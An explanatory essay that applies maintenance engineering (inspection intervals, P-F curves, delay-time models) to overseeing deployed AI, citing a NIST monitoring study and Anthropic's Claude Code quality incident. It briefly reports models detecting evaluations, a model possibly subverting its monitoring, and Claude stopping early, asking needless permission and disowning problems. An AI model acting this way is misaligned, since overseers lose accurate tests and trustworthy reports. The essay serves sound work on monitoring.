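# Continuous monitoring versus periodic inspection: what machine maintenance can teach about overseeing deployed AI

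## What inspection and monitoring mean for machines and for deployed AI

Maintenance keeps a machine able to do its job, and much of it is finding faults before they stop the machine. Engineers do this in two ways. In periodic inspection, they test or examine the machine at set times, often away from normal operation. In continuous monitoring, they take measurements all or nearly all the time while the machine is in service. Organisations that run AI models for the public now have similar options. They can test a model before release and again at intervals, and they can measure what it does in real use.

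### One pump bearing, three kinds of check

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) operates a research reactor. In slides on the upkeep of its secondary pumps, Behnert explains that they circulate ordinary water, which carries heat from the reactor's coolant to outdoor cooling towers. In such a pump, bearings hold a spinning shaft in place. A rolling bearing has steel balls or rollers that run between two rings. Once a ring has a pit, every ball that passes over it gives the pump casing a small knock.

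A monthly vibration reading picks up those knocks. A technician uses a magnet to attach an accelerometer (a sensor that measures shaking) to the pump and stores the reading in a portable data collector. According to NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008), readings are inconsistent when different people hold a probe by hand against unmarked spots, and the remedy is to glue a smooth steel disc to the casing at each measuring point. The overall reading is a speed in inches per second. On the severity scale in NIST's slides on the reactor pumps, 0.08 to 0.16 is fair and anything above 0.64 is very rough. The collector also splits the shaking by frequency. Each part of a bearing has its own characteristic frequency, so an analyst can often tell which part has the defect.

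An oil sample gives a different kind of evidence, because lubricating oil carries away metal that wears off the moving parts. The technician draws a little oil from the middle of the reservoir, upstream of the filter, and sends it to a laboratory, where a spectrometer identifies up to 21 metals from the light the sample emits. The spectrometer detects only dissolved metal and particles up to about 5 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre across. For larger fragments, the laboratory uses a magnet to pull iron-bearing particles out of the oil. NASA gives sampling every three or six months as typical for machines with at least a year of records. The result describes the oil on the day of sampling and does not show later changes in the pump.

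The third check is a permanently fitted sensor. *Wireless Condition Monitoring for Thrust Bearing End Play*, the vendor Hydro Inc.'s account of its own work, describes a pump with four wireless sensors on the bearing housings of the pump and its motor. They record overall vibration every five minutes and a full vibration trace every hour, plus an extra trace whenever vibration passes an alarm threshold. This gives 288 overall readings a day, compared with one a month from the technician. There are still five-minute gaps between readings, which the company chose to avoid overloading the system with data.

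All three checks are forms of condition monitoring, which Aikin (2021), in *The process of effective predictive maintenance*, defines as measuring equipment parameters such as vibration, temperature and the state of the oil. Krupitzer, Wagenhals and colleagues (2020), who reviewed 150 papers for *A Survey on Predictive Maintenance for Industry 4.0*, divide it into monitoring on request, scheduled monitoring and continuous monitoring. People mostly do the first two by inspection, and sensors do the last. The monthly reading therefore counts as periodic inspection, even though the pump is running at the time. Krupitzer and colleagues caution that even continuous sensor data show only the machine's present state, and that forecasting its remaining life takes further analysis.

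### Potential failure, functional failure and the P-F curve

Engineers need a definition of failure to judge whether a check came in time. A machine reaches functional failure when it no longer does what its users require. Those requirements must be specific. In NASA's example, "to move water" does not adequately describe a pump's function; the description must include details such as flow rate, suction and discharge pressure, and efficiency. The pump has failed once its performance drops below the required minimum, even if the shaft still turns. Apelgren's *Use P-F Intervals to Map, Avert Failures* accordingly allows for partial as well as complete failures, and gives a seized fan-motor bearing as an example of a complete one.

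A potential failure is the first detectable sign that a functional failure is coming. The time between the two is the warning interval, which engineers call the P-F interval.

The P-F curve is the usual picture of this. Reliabilityweb, a trade publication, describes it as having time or operating age on the horizontal axis and resistance to failure on the vertical axis. The line begins at the upper left and runs almost level while the bearing is sound. Then damage begins, and for a while no instrument registers it. P is the point where the line has fallen enough for a measurement to show the change. The line then falls more and more steeply until it reaches F, the functional failure. The warning interval is the horizontal distance from P to F. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bearing first gives an abnormal vibration reading on day 100 and the pump falls below its required flow on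 day 160. The warning interval is then 160 − 100 = 60 days. A monthly inspection round would fall inside it about twice, while a half-yearly oil sample could miss it altogether.

P depends partly on the sensor. According to *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025), the most common failure in correctly installed and lubricated bearings is spalling, a flaking of the metal that starts beneath the surface. Acoustic emission sensors, which register the high-frequency sound of material under stress, can detect spalling early, while low-cost accelerometers mostly detect defects that have reached the surface. The same bearing therefore has an earlier P, and a longer warning interval, with an acoustic emission sensor than with a low-cost accelerometer. In research for the US nuclear regulator, Greene, Casada and colleagues (1995) likewise reported pump degradation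 in nuclear plants that vibration amplitude measurements had not detected in its early stages.

The length of the interval also depends on the way the machine fails. NASA says detailed vibration analysis gives several weeks or months of warning. Across all kinds of equipment, *Condition-Based Maintenance using Sensor Arrays and Telematics* (2013) gives a range from fractions of a second to several decades. A part's resistance to failure often declines exponentially towards the end, so engineers who catch a fault only on this steep final stretch of the curve have almost no warning.

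### From fixed overhauls to condition-based work

Before maintenance relied on signs of this kind, plants used fixed overhauls, replacing or rebuilding parts after a set number of operating hours. The theory was that parts wear out, so more frequent overhauls give more protection. Airline records undermined this theory, and a 1978 study for the US Department of Defense found that for many items the chance of failure did not rise with age. NASA gives the example of thirty identical ball bearings that testers ran to failure under standard procedures. The bearings' lives varied so widely that no single replacement date would have suited them all.

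Alternatives to scheduled maintenance spread from the 1980s, and in the 1990s affordable microprocessors made it practical to measure a machine's condition and repair it when the measurements showed a need. Engineers call this condition-based maintenance. NASA still recommends fixed intervals where abrasion, corrosion or fatigue clearly links failure to age. American nuclear plants also still rely on labour-intensive periodic inspection and testing, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Wireless Sensor Modalities at a Nuclear Plant Site to Collect Vibration Data*, which recommends a move to wireless sensing.

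A condition-based policy does not guarantee a warning either. *Machine and Component Residual Life Estimation through the Application of Neural Networks* (2007) includes the records of eight pumps over 791 days. Staff stopped a pump because of a condition-based warning eight times, and a pump failed eleven times. The paper's tentative explanation is that staff applied the policy inconsistently and took readings very rarely. Staff may even have taken some of the last readings before a stop after signs of trouble were visible, in which case the readings only confirmed what they could already see.

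### The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system, like a pump set, is an assembly. The model weights are its central part. They are numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whoever deploys the model writes instructions that accompany each request. Many systems also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Serving software routes requests to the processors that run the model and returns the responses. Users send the requests, which together with the responses make up the production traffic.

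Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, include cloud servers, processors, tools, classifiers and user interactions in what an overseer may need to monitor. Any of these can change while the model's weights stay the same. A company can rewrite the model's instructions in an afternoon, a vendor can add a feature, and users can find a purpose that nobody tested. NASA makes a comparable point about a motor and pump, which can fail through the windings, bearings, shaft, impeller, controller or seals. Evaluating the model alone is useful, but like testing a bearing on a laboratory rig, it doesn't test the rest of the assembly.

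The parts may also belong to different organisations. A developer may hold the weights while another firm writes the instructions and sees the traffic. According to earlier work cited by Rao and colleagues, developers do not know how people are using their model unless the deploying company monitors that use and reports back. A pump's owner, by contrast, can normally put a sensor wherever it is needed.

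### What counts as inspection and what as monitoring

For AI, inspection means evaluation, which uses a prepared set of tasks or prompts and a rule for scoring the responses. Developers and outside testers run evaluations before release and can repeat them afterwards, on a schedule or after an update. Because the tester controls the inputs, results from March and September can be compared. The weakness Rao and colleagues put first is that a controlled test leaves out much of what happens in real use. A model given the same task twice may also respond differently, so a score is an estimate from a sample. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated.

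Monitoring uses data from production traffic or from the people who generate it. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained for one purpose, can score each request or response for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to obtain malware. A language model can also read whole transcripts and judge them against written criteria, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Some of these monitors also read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. Automated reading is attractive because, according to one work in NIST's review, human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems.

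Usage statistics cover more of a system's use, but in less detail. Clio, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, summarises patterns across many conversations, which helps protect privacy, but its developers acknowledge that it cannot establish with certainty what a user intended. User reports can reveal problems that no one thought to measure, but they are a skewed sample. A participant in a NIST workshop expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to reply.

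Functional failure is harder to define for deployed AI. A pump fails when it can no longer deliver its required flow and pressure. Workshop participants were still asking whether anyone had set performance baselines for deployed AI, and how far a system should stray from its baseline before someone acts. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Without an agreed definition of functional failure, an overseer cannot measure a warning interval, however much data the monitors collect.

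### NIST AI 800-4 and the question of cadence

NIST AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues that NIST published in March 2026, surveys what practitioners find difficult. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025. The first, for federal specialists, had 33 attendees; the second, for outside experts, had 26; and the third, for a wider consortium, had 157. (The methods appendix gives a total of over 250, but these figures sum to 216.) The study also included a literature review, which grew from 23 papers to 87 and had a cut-off in June 2025.

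Staff drafted a set of categories from the first papers, with some help from three language models, and revised it after participants had criticised it. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are only near-verbatim. All this makes the study good evidence about the problems that practitioners recognise. It offers no measurements of how well any method of monitoring works. The six resulting categories are broad:

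| Category | Central question | Example of what to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | When a model has become stale |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | How much downtime a type of task causes |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | How well people and AI perform together over time |
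| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Whether use stays within acceptable-use policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Which wider side effects the operator can measure |

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, "potentially 'continuous'", and they include evaluation in it. That suits a survey of the field, but it merges two activities that a maintenance engineer has to choose between. By the engineer's definition, a quarterly evaluation is an inspection, and a classifier that scores live traffic is a monitor. A judge model that reads one in every hundred conversations, once a night, is harder to classify. It uses data from real use, as the classifier does, but a serious failure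 in the morning could go unread until that night, or never be read at all.

Workshop participants ran into the same difficulty. They asked how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether dates or events should determine the timing, and how often to re-evaluate a model already in service. Rao and colleagues list these questions as open, along with questions from the literature about what should trigger a new evaluation and when it is safe to stop.

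Overseers of a deployed AI system need to decide which failures to look for with scheduled tests, which to look for with monitors in service, and how often to run each so that there is time to act. For a pump, engineers can begin to answer the same questions from the warning interval, the reliability of the test and the consequences of a missed fault. Their methods were developed on equipment that wears and that behaves the same whether or not someone is measuring it. An AI system's weights do not wear, its users keep changing and it may recognise a test, so each method has to be assessed separately to see whether it still holds.

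## Which failures give a warning

Maintenance engineers start by listing the ways a machine can fail. For each one, they ask whether anything measurable changes beforehand, early enough for someone to act. This is the first task in reliability-centred maintenance, a method for choosing what to inspect, what to replace on a schedule and what to leave alone. Airlines developed the method, and it is still official policy in the US military (DoD, 2024).

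The industry standard for the method is SAE JA1011. Conscious Reliability's *SAE JA1011 Standard* (2026) explains that the analyst starts with where the machine operates and what its users need from it, and only later considers tasks that might predict or prevent a failure. NASA gives the example of a chilled-water system. The flow can stop because a motor or pump fails, a pipe leaks badly or blocks, or a valve is in the wrong position. The flow can also be too weak, or the water too warm, and each of these problems has its own causes. The analyst decides what to do about each cause separately. A worn pump bearing and a valve left shut can both stop the flow, but the bearing may give weeks of warning and the valve gives none.

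### Six patterns of failure against age

Fixed overhauls relied on age as the warning sign. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 study by F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines, undermined them. Nowlan and Heap plotted how the risk of failure changed with age for many kinds of aircraft item, and the curves fell into six shapes.

Each curve shows the conditional probability of failure, which is the chance that an item fails in the next interval given that it has survived so far. If R(t) is the share of items that survive to age t, the conditional probability over a further interval h is:

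(R(t) − R(t + h)) / R(t)

A simple count of failures can mislead. Suppose that in a fleet of 1,000 valves, 100 fail in the first 1,000 hours, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. The count falls only because fewer valves are still running. The risk to each running valve is 10% in every period (100/1,000, 90/900 and 81/810). A valve that has run for 2,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next 1,000 as a new one, so replacing it does not reduce the risk. In general, if R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is a constant failure rate, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−λh), which does not depend on age.

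The table uses Nowlan and Heap's letters for the six curves, which Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* describes. The percentages, including those from two later studies, come from WBDG, an online guide to the design and upkeep of buildings.

| Pattern | Risk of failure as the item ages | United Airlines, 1968 | Sweden, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High when new, then low and steady, then climbing (the "bathtub") | 4% | 3% | 3% |
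| B | Steady or slowly rising, then climbing sharply | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| C | Slowly rising, with no sharp climb | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a steady level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| E | The same at every age | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| F | High when new, then steady or very slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

Only patterns A and B, which account for 6% of the United items, have a distinct age at which items begin to wear out. Patterns D, E and F account for 89% and have no wear-out zone, so an overhaul at a fixed age has no wear-out to prevent. Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever age the airline chose.

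Overhaul can also do harm. A technician taking a working machine apart may damage a part or reassemble it badly, and new parts can be defective. NASA warns that scheduled overhaul often raises the failure rate of a complex system in this way. Suppose 100 machines each have a 1% chance of failing in an ordinary month and a 3% chance in the first month after an overhaul. Without overhauls, they would have about 12 failures a year. With two overhauls a year, each machine would spend two months at 3% and ten at 1%, and the total would rise to about 16.

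The percentages have limits as evidence. According to Reliable, they count types of item, so a part that fails every week has the same weight as one that fails once in ten years. NASA and WBDG nonetheless describe them as shares of all failures. Some data are also missing, because if staff always remove a part at 5,000 hours, they can't observe how it behaves at 6,000. This was less of a problem for United, which drew the curves while it was lengthening the time between overhauls. Borrowing another industry's numbers is also risky, since patterns A and B make up 20% of the Navy's items, over three times United's share. In all three studies, however, items with a clear wear-out age were a minority.

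Age predicts failure mainly in simple parts. Tyres, brake pads and compressor blades wear or fatigue in one dominant way, so many of them fail at a similar age. A pump contains many such parts, each with its own way of failing, so pumps as a whole have no common age of failure. The US Navy's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Handbook* (2007) summarizes this as "Simple components wear out, complex systems break down". Even for a simple part, Nowlan and Heap allowed scheduled rework only if most units survive to the chosen age and the rework restores their resistance to failure.

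### When a warning is usable

A failure that has no link to age can still give a warning. Writers on maintenance sometimes confuse having no link to age with giving no warning. *TM 5-698-2*, the US Army's manual on the method, counts condition monitoring as a form of preventive maintenance, then states that preventive maintenance has no benefit where failures are purely random. WBDG recommends condition monitoring for those random failures, and it has the better case. A constant failure rate means that a bearing's hours of use don't help predict when it will fail. But a vibration reading is evidence of the bearing's current condition, and a pitted bearing shakes whether it has run for 500 hours or 50,000.

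An on-condition task is a check for a potential failure that leads to a repair only if the check finds one. Gary West, a maintenance engineer writing for Reliabilityweb, lists four conditions for such a task, taken from a widely used version of reliability-centred maintenance called RCM2:

1. The engineer can define a clear sign of potential failure.
2. The warning interval is reasonably consistent.
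3. Staff can practically check the item at intervals shorter than the warning interval.
4. Enough of the warning interval remains after detection to be of use.

A pump bearing can meet the first condition because vibration above a set level is a definite sign. "The pump sounds rough" would be too vague, since two technicians could disagree. The second condition matters because the engineer has to plan for the shortest likely warning. If similar bearings gave 60, 55 and 70 days of warning, a monthly reading would be reasonable. With warnings of 60, 4 and 200 days, the average would be longer, but monthly readings would usually miss the 4-day warning.

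The last two conditions can conflict in practice. The invented bearing described earlier has a 60-day warning interval. With a reading every 30 days, the worst case is a fault that becomes detectable just after a reading. The technician then finds it on day 30 and has 30 days left. That is enough if a spare bearing is in stock. If the supplier needs 45 days, the check reliably detects the fault, but too late to prevent the breakdown. More frequent readings would help, but even a continuous sensor cannot give more than the full 60 days. Setting the interval when the check can miss faults requires a separate calculation.

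### The decision logic

The method also covers the many failures that do not meet these conditions. *TM 5-698-2* arranges the choice as a tree of yes-or-no questions, adapted from one that airlines use. The analyst first asks whether the operator would notice the failure during normal use. If so, the analyst asks whether the failure is hazardous, stops the system from doing its job, or only costs money to repair.

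The analyst then considers the possible tasks in a fixed order: lubricating or servicing the item, inspecting it or checking its function, restoring it, and finally discarding and replacing it. The analyst selects a task only if it suits the way the item fails and is effective. For a hazardous failure, the analyst may combine tasks, and if no combination works, the item must be redesigned. If a failure only interrupts work or costs money, redesign is optional and the owner may decide to let the item fail.

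A single cooling installation can require four different approaches to failure. Staff inspect the main pump's bearing for vibration. They schedule replacements for the rubber insert that couples the pump to its motor because such a part can harden and crack at a fairly consistent age, as Reliable suggests in an invented example. They replace an indicator lamp only after it burns out. If a single controller fault could shut off cooling without warning and endanger people, and no check would reveal it in time, the owner has to change the design, perhaps by adding a second independent controller.

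The standby pump may have seized months ago, but nobody notices as long as the main pump works. This is a hidden failure, and it causes harm only when a second failure follows. Looking for a warning interval doesn't help because the fault already exists, so staff have to start the standby pump and see whether it delivers water. Engineers call this failure-finding, and the Army's manual includes it only in the branch for hidden failures.

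Running to failure is a deliberate choice in this scheme. The Army's manual requires preventive work to cost less than letting the item fail, counting lost business as well as the repair. An airline, for example, would count the revenue lost from a cancelled flight. WBDG gives a shorter decision tree with four outcomes: monitor the condition, act at fixed intervals, redesign or accept the risk, or run to failure. The tree has no question about hidden failures, and WBDG cautions that quick analyses based on records and staff knowledge can miss rare hidden failures.

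### Sorting the failures of a deployed AI system

Age in service is a poor guide to an AI system's risk of failure because fixed model weights do not wear. NASA describes failure as occurring when the stress on an item exceeds its resistance. Use lowers a bearing's resistance, but a model with fixed weights keeps the same resistance to any given request. The stress on it changes as people make new kinds of requests.

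Scheduled replacement still makes sense when a failure depends on a known date rather than on hours in service. An assistant that answers questions about income tax will give wrong answers once new rates take effect, and the operator knows that date in advance. The same is true when a supplier announces when it will switch off an old version of a search tool.

**Gradual decline as users or data change** is the AI failure most like a worn bearing. In a hypothetical case, a customer-service assistant answers 90% of requests correctly at release and loses one percentage point a month as customers ask about newer products. The operator has set a minimum of 84%, and graded samples of production traffic can reliably show a fall of two points. The potential failure becomes detectable after two months and the functional failure comes after six, which leaves a warning interval of four months. An on-condition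 task suits this failure well, but the interval may not be consistent. One large new customer could suddenly change the mix of requests and eliminate the warning. The task also needs an agreed minimum, which the practitioners in NIST's workshops often did not have.

**A sudden change at an update** gives users no warning interval. The system works under the old version and fails under the new one, so the first detectable sign in service appears at the same time as the failure, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. This kind of failure resembles the early failures that follow a machine overhaul. But the operator chooses when to update and can run an event-triggered test just before release. It can also send the new version to a small share of users first. Those users still get no warning, but everyone else has a warning interval, which runs from the first detectable sign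 in the small group to the wider release.

**A fault present since release that only rare inputs expose** is a hidden failure. Nothing deteriorates before the rare input arrives, so no trend in the production traffic will reveal the fault. Repeating the same test makes sense for the standby pump, which may start in March and be seized in September. But a model with fixed weights that passes a set of prompts in March will pass the same set in September, apart from random variation in its responses. Failure-finding for AI therefore has to use new inputs, and the number needed grows as the fault gets rarer. If the possible harm is severe and no practical search would find the fault, the engineer's rule points to redesign, for example by removing the tool through which the model could do the damage.

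**Harm that builds up across many users** can have a warning interval that no single conversation reveals. An assistant might nudge a very large number of people towards the same investment, or lead many of them to stop checking its answers. Each response could pass review. Any warning sign would be in totals and trends, such as the share of users who accept a recommendation without reading it. A monitor that scores responses one at a time would miss it, however often it ran. The first of the four conditions is the hardest to meet here, because someone has to define the harm and choose a measure before there is anything to track.

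One incident can belong to more than one of these groups, and the Claude Code incident of spring 2026 did.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reads and edits the files in a user's project. It consists of a Claude model inside a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and conversation history. On April 14, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported complaints from developers that Claude was ignoring instructions, taking inappropriate shortcuts and making more mistakes in complex work. Nine days later Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the problems to three changes. All three faults were in the harness, and Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves were not to blame.

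The first change lasted 34 days, from March 4 to April 7. Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed. They could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most kept the default.

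The test detected the drop. The mistake was in deciding how much of a drop was acceptable, which is different from missing a fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal evaluations and staff use caught none of the three problems, which is too strong for this one.

The second change introduced a bug that lasted 15 days, from March 26 to April 10. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of a conversation so that they don't have to process all of it again at every turn, and they delete the copy after a period of inactivity. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour, Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things,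 repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only under an unusual condition, in sessions that had gone idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code. The reviewer found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7, which came out three weeks after the bug did, but missed it when running on Opus 4.6.

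The third change was in place from April 16 to 20. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the company's evaluations, but the instruction, together with other changes to the prompt, made the model's code worse.

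For affected users, none of the three changes had a warning interval. The periods of 34, 15 and 4 days measure how long each fault affected them. An evaluation run on the first of each month would have fallen within the first two periods, on April 1, but missed the third. Even a daily evaluation made up of short, fresh tasks could miss a fault that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

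### What users found and what the wider test found

Users noticed a problem long before anyone could explain it. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not easily tell them from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together the complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's early replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open about the problems. In its own report, the company said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

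During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the length limits. That result concerns only the third change, the length limits. It played no part in reversing the effort setting on April 7 or fixing the bug on April 10, and it doesn't measure how much worse Claude Code had become overall. Nolan also reports that Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks in its own work, while Anthropic isolated the effect of an instruction on one evaluation.

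A drop of 3% is also hard to see in a small test. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes 70% of tasks with the old instructions and 67% with the new ones. If each version attempts a separate sample of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 200) ≈ 0.046

That is 4.6 percentage points, larger than the real drop. Each version would have to attempt about 1,900 tasks for a three-point drop to equal two standard errors. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Anthropic has not said how large its evaluations were, so it is unclear whether chance explains why the earlier ones showed no drop. Their narrow range was evidently part of the problem, since the company found the drop only after adding other evaluations.

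The most detailed evidence from users has the opposite weakness, since there is a lot of data but the cause is uncertain. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse 6,852 of their own session files. LeadDev attributes the work to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Claude read 6.6 files per edit between January 30 and February 12, but 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

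These are definite, countable signs of the kind an on-condition task needs. But judging by the counts, the baseline rests on about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period. The user had meanwhile gone from a few sessions at a time to ten or more across ten projects, so different work could account for some of the change. The timing also fits poorly with Anthropic's list of changes, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of them. The analysis attributed the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users. A member of the Claude Code team, bcherny, replied on a public forum that the setting changed only the display, not the reasoning itself. The users' symptoms were real but did not by themselves identify the cause.

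The user had written a small program that stepped in whenever Claude tried to stop early, asked for needless permission or disowned a problem. It stepped in 173 times in the 17 days after March 8. The analysis included the user's suggestion that Anthropic track such corrections across all customers as an early sign of trouble. The reported count of zero before March 8 is weak support, because the user added each phrase to the program's list after Claude had already misbehaved in that way. Tracking corrections across many customers is still a reasonable idea. Each correction comes after a failure has reached someone, but a rise in corrections among the first users of an update could warn the operator before the rest receive it.

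Whether users notice a failure depends on how they use the system. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code can see a drop in quality and correct it, while in an automated pipeline the error may surface only several tasks later. The same fault can therefore be evident to one customer and hidden from another, so the first question in the Army's decision tree needs a separate answer for each kind of use. An operator that relies on complaints will hear mainly from people who watch the output.

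Anthropic's planned remedies are suited to failures that arrive with an update. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it will also add a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which a new version runs for some time before the company relies on it. These create a warning interval that most users did not have before. They work only if early use resembles later use, and the second change shows that the two can easily differ. Anthropic also plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, which would remove the experiment that ran only inside the company. To catch a bug like the one in March, some of them would still have to leave a session idle for over an hour and then return to it.

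## How often to run scheduled tests

A monthly reading of a pump bearing is certain to fall inside a 60-day warning, while a half-yearly reading usually misses it. Let w be the warning interval and T the time between tests. If a fault is equally likely to start at any moment, and the test never misses a fault that is present, the probability that a test falls inside the warning is:

min(1, w/T)

If a fault gives 60 days of warning before it causes a failure, and tests run every 180 days, the chance that a test falls within the warning period is 60/180, or one in three. The chance rises to 1 if tests run at least every 60 days.

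### Slow repairs and imperfect tests

The plant also needs time to act. If it takes r days to get a part and fit it, a test prevents the breakdown only if it finds the fault in the first w − r days of the warning, so T must be no more than w − r. A 45-day wait for a new bearing cuts the longest safe interval from 60 days to 15. If r is longer than w, no test schedule will help, and the plant has to keep a spare or find an earlier sign of the fault.

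Tests also miss faults. Suppose each test catches 80% of faults, and a miss on one test doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. Two tests inside the warning then catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. The half-interval rule therefore sets T at half of w, so that two tests fall inside each warning.

The 96% includes faults found too late to repair in time. Take the 60-day warning again, with a reading every 30 days and a repair that takes 20 days. The first reading always leaves at least 30 days, which is enough for the repair. The second leaves between 0 and 30 days, so it leaves the required 20 days only a third of the time. The share of faults caught in time is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 × 1/3, or about 85%. For both readings to always leave enough time, T has to be at most (w − r)/2, which is 20 days here.

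For dangerous failures, two tests may be too few. In his article for Reliabilityweb, West describes a pair of formulas from the US Naval Air Systems Command. If θ is the probability that one inspection detects the fault, and P is the acceptable probability of missing it every time, the number of inspections needed inside the warning is:

n = ln(P) / ln(1 − θ), and T = w/n

West's example is a structure held by 12 hidden bolts, which may collapse if any four fail. The warning interval is two years, an inspector spots a loosening bolt 90% of the time, and the owner accepts a risk of 0.00001. The formula gives n = 5, or an inspection every 0.4 years, compared with once a year under the half-interval rule. Raising the detection rate θ to 95%, or accepting a risk ten times higher, lengthens the interval only to about half a year.

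The example treats the owner's figure, the chance of a collapse in any year, as the chance that every inspection misses a bolt that is already loosening. Bolts don't loosen every year, so this error makes the schedule stricter than the owner asked for. The assumption that misses are independent is more dangerous, because if a bracket blocks the view of a bolt, five inspections will miss it as surely as one.

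### One run of an AI test as an inspection

West doubts anyone would choose an inspection that detects an existing fault less than 75% of the time. A single run of an AI test can easily do worse. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 short prompts that most people find easy, such as one asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The prompts formed 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times.

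The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a family, four for each variant. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16 attempts.

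Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes passed. An overseer can find the intermittent failures by repeating the test. If a model fails a prompt one time in six, a single run finds the fault with a probability of 17%, and it takes 17 runs to find it with a probability of 95%. Repeating the test won't reveal a fault that appears only in a variant the test leaves out, so the overseer also needs to test more variants. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one failing prompt. In such a family, a tester who picked one of the four prompts at random would choose the failing one a quarter of the time.

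These are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it, and they tested single responses without tools. But the results show that θ for one run on one wording can be far below the 80% or 90% that engineers assume for a bearing or a bolt.

A technician learns little from a second vibration reading taken an hour after the first, but an AI tester can run hundreds of varied prompts on a model in that hour. Testers can therefore raise θ by running more prompts on each test date, and set T according to how quickly new faults can appear and cause harm.

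### The delay-time model

The formulas above treat the warning interval as a single number. In the 1980s the British researchers A. H. Christer and W. M. Waller developed a model that lets the interval vary and includes the cost of inspecting. They used the term "delay time" for the time between the first detectable sign of a defect and the failure.

In the basic model, defects start at random, at an average of k a year, and an inspection every T finds all those present. A defect that starts soon after an inspection has to survive nearly the whole interval to be found, and one that starts just before the next inspection has to survive only briefly. If F(s) is the share of delay times no longer than s, averaging over all possible starting points gives the share of defects that end in a breakdown:

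b(T) = 1 − (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [1 − F(s)] ds

If every delay time equals w, this gives zero for T up to w and 1 − w/T beyond it, in agreement with the first formula. The yearly cost is then:

C(T) = k × [b(T) × cost of a breakdown + (1 − b(T)) × cost of a planned repair] + cost of an inspection / T

In this invented example, a group of pumps develops two defects a year. Delay times vary widely, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. A breakdown costs $20,000, a planned repair $2,000 and an inspection $300.

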